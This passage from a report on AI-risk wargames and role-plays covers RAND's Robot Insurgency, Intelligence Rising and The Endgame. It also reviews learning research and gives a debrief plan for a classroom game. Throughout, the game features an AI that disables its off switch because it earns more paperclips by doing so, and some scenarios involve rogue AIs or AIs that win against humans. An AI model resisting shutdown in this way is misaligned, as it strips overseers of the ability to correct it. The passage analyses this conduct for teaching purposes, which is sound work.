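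The players also found that they lacked some ordinary information. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which systems those were, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They were also unsure whether the government could shut down particular kinds of robot or vehicle without shutting down all of them. These gaps are a better result than any opinion about how likely a robot insurgency is, because an official can go back to the office and find out whether such a list or power exists.

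The exercise was bound to produce some of its findings. RAND designed it to discover what capabilities and plans officials would want in a crisis, and the officials wanted more of both, but they didn't have to weigh the cost against preparing for a pandemic. Every group also learned in the second turn that a rogue AI was to blame, because the research team had chosen to focus on loss of control. Its funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent supporters of research on AI risk, though RAND says its donors have no influence over findings.

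The participants were closer to real decision-makers than those in most such games. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, mainly from RAND. The mix varied between runs; all 11 people in the last one had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the run before.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a sister scenario, Two Moonshots. In it, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already built it and asks the government for support. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. Each group's advice followed from what it believed about AGI at the start. The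 exercise helped colleagues see which belief they disagreed about, though it didn't show who was right.

Later exercises had a similar practical result. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players without an agreed threshold for a national crisis spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding.

### Forty players in an hour and a half

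The AI entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix designed The Endgame for a conference. About 40 people play it in one room, and games of this size are often called megagames. Teams of about three play companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI. Teams announce what they want to do, and the game master decides what happens. The game lasts three rounds.

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who attended a test session in Berkeley, lists what went wrong. Teams had no resources to spend, so only the game master's judgement limited what they could do in a turn. Players disagreed about whether the AI team was a conscious superintelligence or a gang of criminals using powerful software. The three people playing the public could only complain for two rounds, then attempted a coup that nobody resolved. Phoenix had already removed the European Union from the game because its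 players had also been idle.

Even so, a participant who had also played the AI Futures Project's exercise thought they had learned about as much from the hour and a half as from the six hours. That is one person's tentative impression, and someone who has already played the long game may get more from a short one. It also conflicts with the experience of Gruetzemacher, who told Axios that Intelligence Rising has a version of about three hours but that attempts to shorten it further don't work.

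The two views are compatible if the games teach different things. Players can see in an hour and a half that companies, governments and investors want different things from AI, but they need longer to make a promise, benefit from it for two turns and then have to decide whether to break it. The treaty in the Singapore game only mattered because the players had spent hours on it.

| Exercise | Time | Players | Who decides the results | Who or what is the AI |
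|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Four to five hours | Usually four teams | Facilitator, with dice | A technology the teams develop |
| AI 2027 exercise | Six hours or more | About a dozen | Facilitator | One player, with goals drawn at random |
| Robot Insurgency | Two hours | 10 to 16 | The script, mostly | A threat described in briefings |
| The Endgame | An hour and a half | About 40 | Game master | A team of three |

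### Group size, briefing and place

The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of participants. Four players or teams can form six pairs, and twelve can form 66. In the Munich group's second session, each month in the game lasted ten minutes, enough for each player to have perhaps two proper conversations before the next update. An organiser with 40 people can either run several small games in parallel or accept that most players will learn about most events from an announcement.

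The facilitator's time is limited too. With four teams taking two actions each, the facilitator has eight decisions to make per turn, plus research. At two minutes each, the eight decisions take 16 minutes, during which the players have nothing to decide. A second facilitator or a short break for negotiation fills that time.

For the early role-plays, Avin and colleagues tried meeting each player for 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to discuss their role and the questions that interested them. These meetings work well for busy officials, who might otherwise read nothing, but they would take the facilitator up to four hours for a game of eight. Avin and colleagues also tried asking players to do their own reading, and for the structured game they wrote sheets describing each organisation and character. RAND puts all the necessary information in the briefing that opens each turn, which suits a crisis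 because real officials would also be hearing the facts for the first time.

Players need guidance on how boldly to act. If everybody does only what their government would probably do, the game becomes slow and predictable. Avin and his co-authors suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening in reality. This is a good rule to read aloud at the start, because it allows surprises without letting every player take extreme actions.

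Online play leaves a better record than in-person play, though Gruetzemacher's online players got distracted by their email. The Alphabet player in the Singapore game reconstructed events from the chat history, whereas a facilitator at a table has to remember who said what while also running the game. An in-person group can get some of the same benefit by having teams write down each action before announcing it and by appointing a notetaker, as RAND does.

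### Who decides what happens

When a human facilitator decides the results, players can try anything, but the results depend on the facilitator's opinions. Late in the Singapore game, the Americans offered to submit to China to avert disaster, and the ending depended on how likely the facilitator thought the offer was to succeed. The facilitator gave it a very low chance because the United States had a populist president at the time, and the dice roll failed. Another facilitator might have thought a frightened president quite likely to make peace.

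The facilitator can reduce the effect of their own bias by stating the odds before rolling the dice. Suppose a team tries to persuade a rival's engineers to defect. The facilitator says "I think this has a 30% chance" and explains why. The other players then have a minute to object, and someone who knows how such engineers are paid may lower the number to 10%. The players have then discussed a real question and helped set the odds. This doesn't work for secret actions, which the facilitator has to note down and explain at the end. Avin and colleagues end their games by revealing everything hidden and asking players where they disagreed with a ruling, partly to challenge the facilitator's biases.

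Fixed rules treat all players alike and let a less experienced person run the game. They work best for things that happen every turn, such as research. But they can't resolve problems like a missing treaty clause, and players who learn them well may start to focus on the numbers, like the Project Basilisk player whose guide was entirely about customers and cash. The usual compromise, also used in Intelligence Rising, is to handle research with rules and politics with the facilitator's judgement.

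Some organisers now use a language model as game master. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, built such a game for a retreat. Each round, five teams privately submit their decisions, and the AI processes them together and writes the next chapter of the story. According to the website, the game involves no dice or luck, so the outcome depends on strategy and negotiation.

A model can deal with five teams' plans in seconds, which would have helped the harried game master of The Endgame. But even without dice, the results still depend on chance and opinion, because the model may well give a different story for the same plans and has been trained on a great deal of writing about how AI races are supposed to end. Players may also accept its rulings too readily because no person in the room made them.

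An organiser can check in an afternoon whether the model's rulings vary by chance by submitting the same set of plans ten times. If China wins seven times and loses three, the game involves luck, and the players should be told. The organiser can also change a single detail, such as the name of the country behind a plan, to see whether the ruling changes. During the session, a person should read each ruling before the players see it and be able to overrule it.

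### Bringing in newcomers

In the Singapore game, the player leading China had played before, used secret moves from the first turn, and later called this a little unfair to the others. Alphabet's player triggered the final crisis partly because he didn't know how to act in secret. A practice turn that doesn't count would have helped. During that turn, everyone should take one public and one secret action, since those are the parts people misunderstand.

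In the structured game that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, each team had two people, such as a president and a defence secretary, or a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory. The organiser can then pair a newcomer with someone who knows the subject. It is better to give the newcomer the senior role, because a president who knows nothing about AI has to ask an adviser for explanations, as a real president would. If the expert holds the senior role, the newcomer may just watch.

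Other roles need no technical knowledge. The designer who wrote about The Endgame recommends an idea from Watch the Skies, another megagame, in which one player runs the news and writes bulletins from interviews with the others. A journalist can ask naive questions without embarrassment, and the other players learn what is going on from the bulletins. The public is a harder role, as the failed coup showed, because three people with no powers can't do much. But if they vote in an election at the end of each turn, the politicians have someone to explain themselves to.

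Newcomers also need a short glossary. Someone who first hears "weights" during a negotiation may not want to ask what it means. One printed page can explain that a model's weights are the numbers that make it work, so a spy who copies them has stolen the model.

### Sessions for the public and for students

Members of the public could join several of these exercises in 2025 and 2026. The Munich and Montréal sessions took open registrations and required no expertise, and the Munich organisers billed theirs as the first of its kind in Europe. But open registration alone doesn't attract people who know AI only from films. The Munich listing invited people who were interested in what AI will become and wanted to spend time with "cool nerds", which will have appealed mainly to those who already followed the subject.

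Festival sessions reach a wider audience but are shorter. *Decision-Making at the Edge*, a 40-minute session at SXSW London in 2026, had speakers from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Technology Strategy Roleplay. They presented Science 2030, a role-play about AI in scientific research, and led the audience through a live exercise in spotting future developments. The session was long enough to show people what such a game is like, but too short to play a full one.

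The crisis format suits students of international affairs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. The organisers presented their research on AI and national security before starting the crises, so participants didn't need to know the subject beforehand.

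CSER's *Intelligence Rising* mentions an educational board game for younger players among the five versions developed. A teacher with only one lesson could run a single turn of a larger game. Four teams would have five minutes to negotiate a treaty, then secretly write down whether they will keep it. The class would spend the rest of the hour discussing the reasons for their choices.

People can also watch a role-play on film. Labocine's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) lists a 75-minute British documentary of that name, in which the historian Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States take part in a war game on AI. A film can reach far more people than a live session, but its viewers don't make the players' decisions themselves.

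### Are the results forecasts?

Axios wrote that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition between AI companies. That mistakenly treats the games as evidence of what will happen. Readers can easily make this mistake when they learn that the same thing happened in game after game.

Some evidence suggests that role-play can help with prediction. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, who asked people to predict decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the real parties' decisions.

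In those studies, however, the researchers could compare each prediction with a real decision. Nobody can yet do that for a game that runs into the 2030s and ends with superintelligence. The method's success in ordinary conflicts is a reason to take its results seriously as possibilities, but it doesn't show how often they will come true.

Playing more games doesn't fix this either. If a race had developed in all 17 of the games with written records, and the games were independent, we could be 95% confident that more than 80% of such games produce a race. But that figure would describe Intelligence Rising, with its scarce talent and single winner, and would be just as high if real companies were about to sign a treaty.

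The games aren't independent of each other. The same few people designed the rules, ran the sessions, decided what the players' actions led to and wrote up the results, as Gruetzemacher and Avin acknowledge. If these people expected governments to resort to force, they might in good faith suggest it to a hesitant player, rule that it worked, and remember it afterwards. The facilitators told Axios that their concern about military action has grown over the years, which may reflect a change in the players' views or in their own.

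Players also face no real consequences if, for example, they play a chief executive and gamble on an unsafe system, so they may not act as real leaders would. The American player in the Singapore game admitted switching between acting as a plausible government would and acting as an idealist who had somehow got into government. Other players will go to war near the end of a session just to see what happens.

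The best defence of these games is that they were never meant to give probabilities. The Hoover Institution (2026) said it had not designed its June technology exercises to make specific forecasts. A game can show that an option exists if just one player finds it, as with China's omitted clause. Whether such an omission happens in 1% of negotiations or 50%, anyone drafting an AI treaty can now compare the final text with the earlier draft.

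A game can also expose an assumption. In the AI Futures Project's two scenarios, the humans won one and the AIs won the other. This suggests that the result may depend heavily on which government is worried about AI, which is a more useful conclusion than that the chances are even. People can investigate the effect of that difference with evidence about computing power and alliances.

An organiser who writes up a session should therefore leave out the score. It is more helpful to list the moves that surprised people, the rulings that changed the course of the game, and the facts that players needed but couldn't find. The organiser should give the facilitator's reason for each ruling, so that a reader who disagrees can see what else would have changed.

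Outsiders could learn more if they could run the games themselves. When the accounts of the Singapore game came out, a reader complained that it was hard to comment without the rules, and the developers replied that many of the rules were unfinished and known only to the team. With a full set of rules and briefings, a facilitator who thinks the danger is exaggerated could run the same game with a similar group. If the companies still raced and the governments still acted late, it would be harder to attribute the pattern to the facilitator.

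## Using perspective-taking, experience and debriefing to teach

Games about AI mostly teach by having players imagine themselves in a role, act and see what happens, or discuss the game afterwards. Psychologists have tested all three methods, though mainly in laboratories, schools and hospitals. The evidence is much better for discussion afterwards than for imagining oneself in a role.

### Imagining a machine and working out its incentives

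Perspective-taking means imagining a situation from another's position to understand what they would think or do. People use the term for several different activities. Suppose a teacher asks why the machine in the ten-turn paper game disabled its off switch. One player says that being unplugged must be frightening. This player is empathizing with the machine and has given it a fear that the rules don't mention. A second says "I wouldn't want anyone to switch me off either", imagining being in the machine's place but keeping their own motives. A third points out that disabling the switch is worth 90 clips and leaving it alone only about 65. This player has worked out what the goal implies without needing to feel or imagine anything.

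Only the calculation explains what the machine did, but most people expect to understand others better by imagining themselves in their position. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described several tests of understanding others to 336 people and asked which test-takers would do better. About 68% chose those told to put themselves in the other person's shoes.

The three psychologists then ran 25 experiments to find out. In the first 15, about 1,100 people judged strangers from pictures or short videos, for example by naming the emotion on a face or spotting a fake smile. The psychologists told some of them to adopt the stranger's perspective and gave the rest no special instructions. In the first experiment, the people without special instructions named an average of 19.1 of 24 emotions correctly, and the perspective-takers named 17.9. Across all 15, perspective-takers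 were less accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Few of the individual experiments showed a clear drop, so it is safer to conclude that perspective-taking didn't help than that it reduced accuracy.

It is hard to imagine being a stranger in a photograph, so the next nine experiments used partners, or strangers who had just talked to each other. Participants predicted each other's taste in films, jokes or weekend activities. Perspective-taking again did not improve accuracy.

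In one of the nine, a role-play, MBA students played either a manager hoping for promotion or the partner reviewing the manager's performance. They read a page of background, held a 20-minute meeting, and guessed what the other character thought the chances of promotion were. Students told to see the meeting from the other character's point of view missed by 25 to 28 percentage points on average, and the others by 21 or 22, a difference that could be chance. The experiment shows that people can play opposite someone for 20 minutes and still be badly wrong about what that person's character believes, but it doesn't show that role-play is useless, because both groups played the roles.

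In the last experiment, 104 people predicted their partner's answers to 20 statements of opinion. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and the rest got no special instructions. The writers got an average of 4.0 answers exactly right, compared with 4.9 for people with no special instructions and 8.6 for those who asked about all 20 statements. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Hardly anyone could tell how well they had done. On average, people thought they had about 14 right, and those who had asked their partner were no more confident than the rest.

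*Perspective Mistaking* also reports an exception that matters for games. In a picture puzzle, Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants estimate how likely Vicki is to look in each box first. Because they know where the violin is, they overestimate the chance that she will try the red box first. In one of the four experiments that used the puzzle, participants told to adopt Vicki's perspective put that chance at 28%, while the other participants put it at 39%. Eyal and colleagues don't count this as insight into Vicki's mind, because the error always runs in one direction and anything that makes people rely less on their own knowledge will reduce it.

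The paper game is more like the violin puzzle than the photographs. The rule sheet contains everything that determines the machine's best move, and a player mainly has to set aside human concerns, such as whether disabling the switch is rude. A role-play can therefore teach which action an incentive favors, but not what a real AI system is like inside or whether it has a goal in the sense that the paper machine does.

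All the experiments were about people, so applying them to machines is an inference, but imagining another's perspective probably works even less well with machines. Couples can guess each other's opinions quite well by assuming they agree, because they often do. A player can't count on a machine sharing their motives in the same way. *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on judging other minds, recommends getting someone's perspective directly as the most widely effective method. A chatbot will also answer questions about itself, but the player can't simply rely on its answers, since even people are often wrong about their own mental processes.

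Human roles cause a milder version of the problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players of Intelligence Rising struggled to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. Someone in Manchester who plays China's leader is presumably acting out a British idea of China. The organiser can invite someone who has dealt with Chinese officials and let players question that person for five minutes.

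The same method works on the other players. At the end of a role-play, before any secrets are revealed, the facilitator can ask each team to write down what it thinks its rivals wanted, and then have the rivals say what they did want. Teams that were confidently wrong will learn more about misreading an opponent than they would from being told to try harder to imagine the opponent's point of view.

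### Learning by doing, and the case against it

Experiential learning means learning by acting, reflecting on what happened, drawing a general lesson and trying again. The standard account is a cycle that the American educational theorist David Kolb published in 1984. For example, a player makes clips for four turns, rolls a 1, and finishes with 40 clips (Kolb's "concrete experience"). The player sees that the shutdown lost six turns of production ("reflective observation") and concludes that a machine that is switched off loses whatever it could still have made ("abstract conceptualisation"). In the next game, the player disables the switch on the first turn to see whether that produces more clips ("active experimentation").

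The model is a useful checklist for an organiser, because many sessions stop after the experience, but it has critics as a theory of how people learn. The Finnish researcher Reijo Miettinen objected in 2000 that nothing in the model necessarily connects one stage to the next. A player can roll the die and play again without reflecting on the result. People also take the stages out of order, for example by starting with a theory and looking for a chance to try it.

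In games of chance, the experience may also be misleading. A player who leaves the switch alone and gets lucky can reflect carefully, conclude that off switches don't matter, and try the same plan again. Nothing in Kolb's cycle would correct this mistake, but a teacher could correct it by putting everyone's scores on the board.

Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark made the best-known general case against learning this way in their 2006 paper *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner who has to search for a solution has little capacity left for noticing why it works. The three researchers cited experiments in which beginners who studied worked examples learned more than beginners who solved the same problems unaided. The advantage of worked examples shrinks as learners come to know the subject.

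The argument applies uncomfortably well to the paper game, because a newcomer who is keeping track of the score, the die, the turns left and the state of the switch may never compare the two plans. A teacher can compare them on the board in three minutes.

In experiments on what he calls productive failure, the learning scientist Manu Kapur asked teenagers who had never studied standard deviation to invent ways of measuring which footballer scored most consistently. They rarely found the proper formula, which the teacher explained afterwards. They did about as well on routine calculations as pupils who had the explanation first, and better on unfamiliar problems and questions about the concept. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies comparing the two orders and found that students who tried the problem first did better by about a third of a standard deviation.

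The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark objected to leaving beginners without guidance, and Kapur's pupils got a full explanation after their failed attempts. Neither position supports having a class play a game without explaining it afterwards. For the off-switch game, the evidence favours letting people play for ten minutes without a hint about the best plan, and then showing them the calculation. A class that hasn't learned about expected values will need them explained first.

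Most of this research is about mathematics and science, where the teacher has a correct answer to give at the end. The paper game also has a correct answer, but a role-play about rival governments doesn't. Its facilitator can explain which rules produced the outcome but can't say what real governments would have done.

### Why lessons stay inside the game

A player who understands why a paperclip machine disabled its off switch may still fail to see the same pattern in a news story about a delivery company's software. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying what was learned in one situation to a new one, and experiments with a famous pair of puzzles show that it seldom happens without help.

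In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a problem in which a doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some people had first read about a general who couldn't send his whole army down one road to a fortress, so he divided it into small groups that arrived by different roads at the same time.

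The story contains the answer, but most readers didn't use it. Pedone et al. (2001), summarising these experiments and later ones by the same researchers, report that about 10% of people found the solution with no story and about 30% after reading one. When the experimenters then hinted that the story might help, roughly another 50% solved the problem, so about half the readers could apply the idea but hadn't thought of it. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that people given a hint did significantly better.

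A debrief can provide the hint, but someone has to show players another case and ask what it has in common with the game. Asking only whether they understood the game is not enough, because the readers had understood the story about the general.

Other research helps with choosing that case. Day and Goldstone, in *Analogical Transfer From a Simulated Physical System* (2011), review studies in which people failed to notice that two situations were alike because the details differed. Vivid details made this worse, while comparing several cases and describing them in general terms helped. Paperclips are memorable, which is good for publicity, but a player may think the lesson is only about paperclips. The more general point that an AI can't finish its job if it's off is easier to apply to other situations.

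Day and Goldstone's own experiments are more encouraging. Students watched an on-screen ball swing between two posts, held by an elastic band on each side. They could influence it only by switching on a fan that blew to the right. Some had to make the ball reach the right-hand post, which meant using the fan only while the ball was moving right. Others had to bring the ball to rest in the middle, which meant using the fan only while the ball was moving left.

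After about ten minutes of this, the students began a task that seemed unrelated. They were given a city that could comfortably hold 500,000 people. It attracted newcomers when its population was below that number and deterred them when it was above, and the students could make it more appealing by advertising. They saw only text and numbers. Some had to raise the population to a million, and others had to stabilize it at 500,000. The equations were essentially the same as the ball's, with advertising in place of the fan.

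Students did better when their goal for the city matched their earlier goal for the ball, whether or not they reported noticing that the tasks were similar. This was also true of people who had only watched the ball simulation, so a teacher who is short of time might reasonably play the off-switch game once at the front of the class.

These results support the hope that players learn something from a game's rules without an explanation. But the students transferred a timing skill within a single session, to a task with the same underlying mathematics. Applying what they learn from a paper game to an argument about AI policy is a much larger step for players. Making a simulation feel natural may not help transfer. Byrge and Goldstone (2011), in *Distinguishing Levels of Grounding that Underlie Transfer of Learning*, found that people transferred more when their physical movements conflicted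 with the forces in the simulation than when the two matched.

Players may also apply a game's assumptions to the real world without noticing. Anderson, Karzmark and Wardrip-Fruin (2019), in *The Psychological Reality of Procedural Rhetoric*, apply Day and Goldstone's finding to SimCity, a game about running a city. Its rules link crime to police presence but not to the availability of weapons. A player who has absorbed those rules may later reason about a real city as if weapons made no difference. Similarly, someone who has played the Civilization mod could come to assume that every new laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, without remembering where the idea came from. Players can only question an assumption they know they have, so the debrief should cover where the game's rules don't apply as well as where they do.

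### What the evidence on debriefing shows

Debriefing is the guided discussion after play in which participants work out what happened, why, and what applies outside the game. Armies have used it for decades, calling it after-action review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. More than half the samples came from medicine, and most involved some kind of simulation.

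People who debriefed did better than those who did not by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three studies that reported unusually large effects. The paper describes the larger figure as a 25% improvement, which means that the average person who debriefed ranked above 75% of the group without a debrief instead of 50%, not that scores were a quarter higher. This is still a large improvement for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average. Longer debriefs were no more effective than short ones in the 17 samples that gave a length, so an organiser who is running late should try shortening the debrief before dropping it.

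Many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefing at random, so some of the difference may come from which teams were chosen. The studies also measured only performance. Better performance in the next simulation is what a surgical team's trainers want, but a class that disables the off switch faster after debriefing has only become better at the paper game, when the aim was to understand AI. The meta-analysis is good evidence that talking about a specific experience helps people learn from it, but only indirect evidence that debriefing after a game about AI will change how they understand AI.

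To count as a debrief, a session had to have participants work things out for themselves, aim at learning rather than judging anyone, discuss specific events, and draw on more than one source of information. A lecture after the game or a solo player's diary doesn't qualify. Someone who has finished Universal Paperclips alone would need to discuss it with at least one other person.

Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without (0.75 against 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator. More structured discussions also seemed to work better, though all the evidence on unstructured ones comes from a single study. Video recordings made no clear difference, so on this evidence, preparing a list of questions is more worthwhile than recording the session.

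Judging people spoils a debrief because they become defensive and hold back information. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, tells leaders to go over the key events, ask questions, avoid blaming individuals and summarise the lessons. A teacher shouldn't mark what pupils say in the discussion. In an exercise for officials, the organiser should promise beforehand not to report anyone's decisions to their employer, particularly if the employer is in the room.

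### A 20-minute debrief for the off-switch game

This plan is for a class that has just played the ten-turn paper game, in which most teams disabled the switch. It is an illustration based on the research above, and nobody has tested it.

| Minutes | Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | What did you do? | "We made clips twice, disabled the switch on turn three and finished with 90." | "The AI went rogue." |
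| 3–8 | What rule made it pay? | "You can't make clips when you're off, and we had enough turns left to make up for the one we spent." | "It didn't want to die." |
| 8–12 | Which rule change would stop it? | "Give us the clips we'd have made after a shutdown. Then disabling the switch loses us ten." | "Tell it not to." |
| 12–16 | Where might this hold outside the game? | "A program that's scored on a month of deliveries and can change its own shutdown timer." | "All AI." |
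| 16–19 | Where would it not? | "A program that answers one question and stops. Being off afterwards costs it nothing." | "Nowhere", or "It's only a game." |

The opening question should be quick and factual. Every team reports its moves and score, and the teacher writes them all up, including those of any team that left the switch alone and got lucky. If someone says the AI went rogue, the teacher can ask which turn that happened on.

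The second question needs the most time because players tend to answer it with ideas about AI from films. When a player says that the machine didn't want to die, the teacher should ask how many points it earned for still being on after turn ten (the answer is none). The teacher works through the two averages on the board after the class has tried to explain the result, because Kapur's findings suggest that an explanation helps most once students have struggled with the problem.

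"Tell it not to" is a poor answer to the third question, but the teacher can help students improve it by asking what happens to the score if the machine disobeys. If the class proposes a penalty of 25 clips, or an inspector who catches three attempts in ten, the order becomes a rule that changes the machine's best plan.

The teacher should have a second case ready for the question about the world outside the game, since few players will think of one unprompted. It needn't involve a computer. For example, a charity might hide bad news from a funder who could close its project, because the staff believe in the work and can't do it without the money. The class then says what in the case corresponds to the clips, the switch and the lost turn. The teacher can ask players who answer "all AI" to name one system, what it is scored on and how it could reach its own switch. A teacher who plans to test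 the class later with the machine that sorts post should leave that example out of this discussion.

Sceptics often give the best answers to the last question. Someone who says that it's only a game probably has a particular rule in mind, and the teacher should ask which rule is unrealistic. "Nobody would let it near its own switch" is a good reply because people can check that assumption against a real system. "Nowhere" is a worse answer than it sounds. A player who thinks every machine will resist being switched off has overgeneralised from the game, and has forgotten that the same machine leaves the switch alone when the game lasts only five turns.

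In the final minute, everyone works alone to complete the sentence "A machine has a reason to disable its off switch when..., but not when...". Two or three confident people can answer all five questions for a group, and the teacher can use the written sentences to see who else was following.

### Players who are upset

A game in which humanity dies out will frighten some people, and a player whose decision caused it may feel guilty, even though the decision was fictional. The organiser should say at the start what the game is about and that anyone can stop without giving a reason. Before the first debrief question, players should put down their role sheets and go back to using their own names. This also helps players who have lied to each other during a long role-play.

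If someone is visibly distressed, a second adult should offer to sit with them somewhere quiet while the discussion continues. The organiser shouldn't press them to describe their feelings to the group. The debriefing that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli studied is not a treatment for distress, and they excluded studies of the counselling sessions that are also called debriefing. In 2002 Suzanna Rose and colleagues reviewed trials of single counselling sessions for people who had been through trauma. They found no evidence that the sessions prevented post-traumatic stress disorder, and recommended that compulsory ones end. A paper game is far less serious than a trauma, but the advice against compulsion seems sensible here too.

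An anxious player may ask whether this is really going to happen. The organiser has no sound basis for answering either "yes" or "no, it's just a game", but can truthfully say that experts disagree, that the designer chose the 10% chance of a shutdown to make the lesson work, and that the class has just found several rules under which the machine doesn't interfere with its off switch. Fear is also a poor sign that the session succeeded, because people can be frightened without learning anything.

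If a pupil was badly upset, the teacher should tell the school's pastoral staff and speak to the pupil again within a day or two. If a player of any age talks about harming themselves, the organiser should stay with them and get professional help immediately.

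## Testing whether players learned what was intended

Organisers can't judge a session by how frightened the players were, so they will probably hand out a feedback form. A session can score well on the form even if nobody understood the argument, because the form might ask only whether players enjoyed themselves, whether they are now more worried about AI, and how much they think they learned.

### Enjoyment, concern, understanding and transfer

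Players enjoyed the ten-turn paper game if they would happily play it again, and it raised their concern if they are more worried about AI than before. They understood it if they can explain why the machine disabled its off switch without saying that it wanted to survive. They have transferred what they learned if they can also work out whether an unfamiliar machine would have the same reason to disable its switch.

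Suppose a player called Maya rates her worry about AI at 3 out of 7 before the game and 6 afterwards. When the teacher asks why, she says she hadn't realised that a computer could be afraid of dying. If the teacher judged the session by average concern, Maya would look like its biggest success, even though she has learned the opposite of the lesson. Outside the classroom, she will now trust any program that shows no sign of feelings, and she may support a ban on chatbots that talk about their emotions, which would do nothing about the incentive in the game.

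Maya's classmate Tom drops from 6 to 4 on concern. He had assumed that every AI would fight to stay on, then noticed that the machine leaves its off switch alone in a five-turn game. He understands the lesson better than Maya does, but he would count as a failure in a survey of concern.

A rise in players' concern is not evidence of understanding. An organiser may still have good reasons to raise concern, but should then say that this is the aim.

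Asking players how much they learned doesn't help much, because their answers largely reflect how much they liked the game. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) combined studies in which students and trainees rated their own knowledge. The ratings were most closely related to how motivated and satisfied people were, and only moderately related to what they had learned.

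### What 43 students made of three games

Anderson and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether players get a game's message, though their study was not about AI. They wanted to know whether procedural rhetoric, the idea that a game's rules can make an argument, works on ordinary players as well as on critics. They had 43 psychology undergraduates play three short games in varying order and answer questions after each one.

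In September 12th, the player looks down on a town full of civilians and a few terrorists, and can bomb any part of it. The bombs take a moment to land and inevitably kill civilians. Other civilians find the bodies, weep, and turn into terrorists. The game opens with a message that this is a simple model of the war on terror.

LIM is much more abstract. The player steers a multicoloured block through a maze of other blocks, which may turn hostile and shove it. Holding down a key disguises the block as one of the others, but it moves more slowly and the player can see less of the maze. If the player holds the key too long, the screen shakes and the block stops. Critics have read LIM as a game about the strain of hiding who you are, particularly for queer people. The third game, Threes JS, is a number puzzle that served as a control.

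| | September 12th | LIM | Threes JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who thought the game was making an argument | 90% | 60% | 5% |
| Average rating for having a message, out of 5 | 3.79 | 3.26 | 1.67 |
| Average rating for bias, out of 5 | 2.99 | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| Related attitude before and after playing | 2.90, then 2.41 | 3.69, then 3.69 | Not measured |

Students who saw an argument in September 12th described it much as its critics do. In their own words, 59% mentioned civilian deaths and 38% mentioned how violence leads to more violence. For LIM, 44% of the answers were that blending in is necessary or useful, nearly the opposite of what the game was meant to convey. Only 16% were that the game encouraged people to be themselves.

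The attitude questions for September 12th measured how willing students were to put moral concerns aside when fighting terrorists. One item compared terrorists to pests in a cornfield. Agreement fell after students played, by more than chance would easily explain. Attitudes to conformity didn't change after LIM, though opposite changes among students who drew opposite lessons from it might have cancelled out.

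Anderson and colleagues are cautious about the result for September 12th. The students could tell what the game was meant to make them think, and rated it the most biased of the three, so they may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. Any game about AI risk has this problem, since a player who has just watched humanity die out knows which answer to "Are you more worried now?" will please the organiser. Questions with right answers are less prone to it, because it is harder for players to give the answer the organiser wants without knowing the material.

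The students better understood the game with more on-screen explanation, but the two games differ in many other ways, so the study can't show how much the explanation mattered. Anderson and colleagues suggest building a game for research in which only one feature changes at a time. The ten-turn paper game would suit this. One class could play with "paperclips" and "off switch" on the rule sheet and another with "points" and "token", and then both classes could say what they think the game was about.

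An organiser can use the study's simplest questions with any game. Before the debrief, players take two minutes to write down whether the game was making an argument and, if so, what it was. If nearly half of them write the opposite of what the designer intended, the facilitator can start the debrief with that misunderstanding.

### How much serious games teach

There is far more research on games that teach school subjects and job skills than on games about AI risk. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) combined 77 comparisons, involving 5,547 learners, between people who learned from a game and people who learned the same material in a more conventional way, such as from a lecture, a text or exercises. On average, the players did 0.29 standard deviations better, so the average player did better than about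 61% of the comparison group.

The researchers also expected games to be more motivating. Across the 31 comparisons that measured motivation, games scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This weakens the case for choosing a game mainly because people will like it more than reading.

Games worked better when they were combined with other teaching, when people had more than one session, and when people played in groups, though Wouters and colleagues had predicted the reverse for group play. Most games about AI risk get only one session, but a role-play followed by a good debrief combines group play with other teaching.

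*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) reached similar conclusions from 65 studies with 6,476 trainees. People who trained with a game scored 11% higher on factual knowledge and 14% higher on practical skills, and retained 9% more. Their confidence in their own ability was 20% higher, a larger difference than for knowledge or skills.

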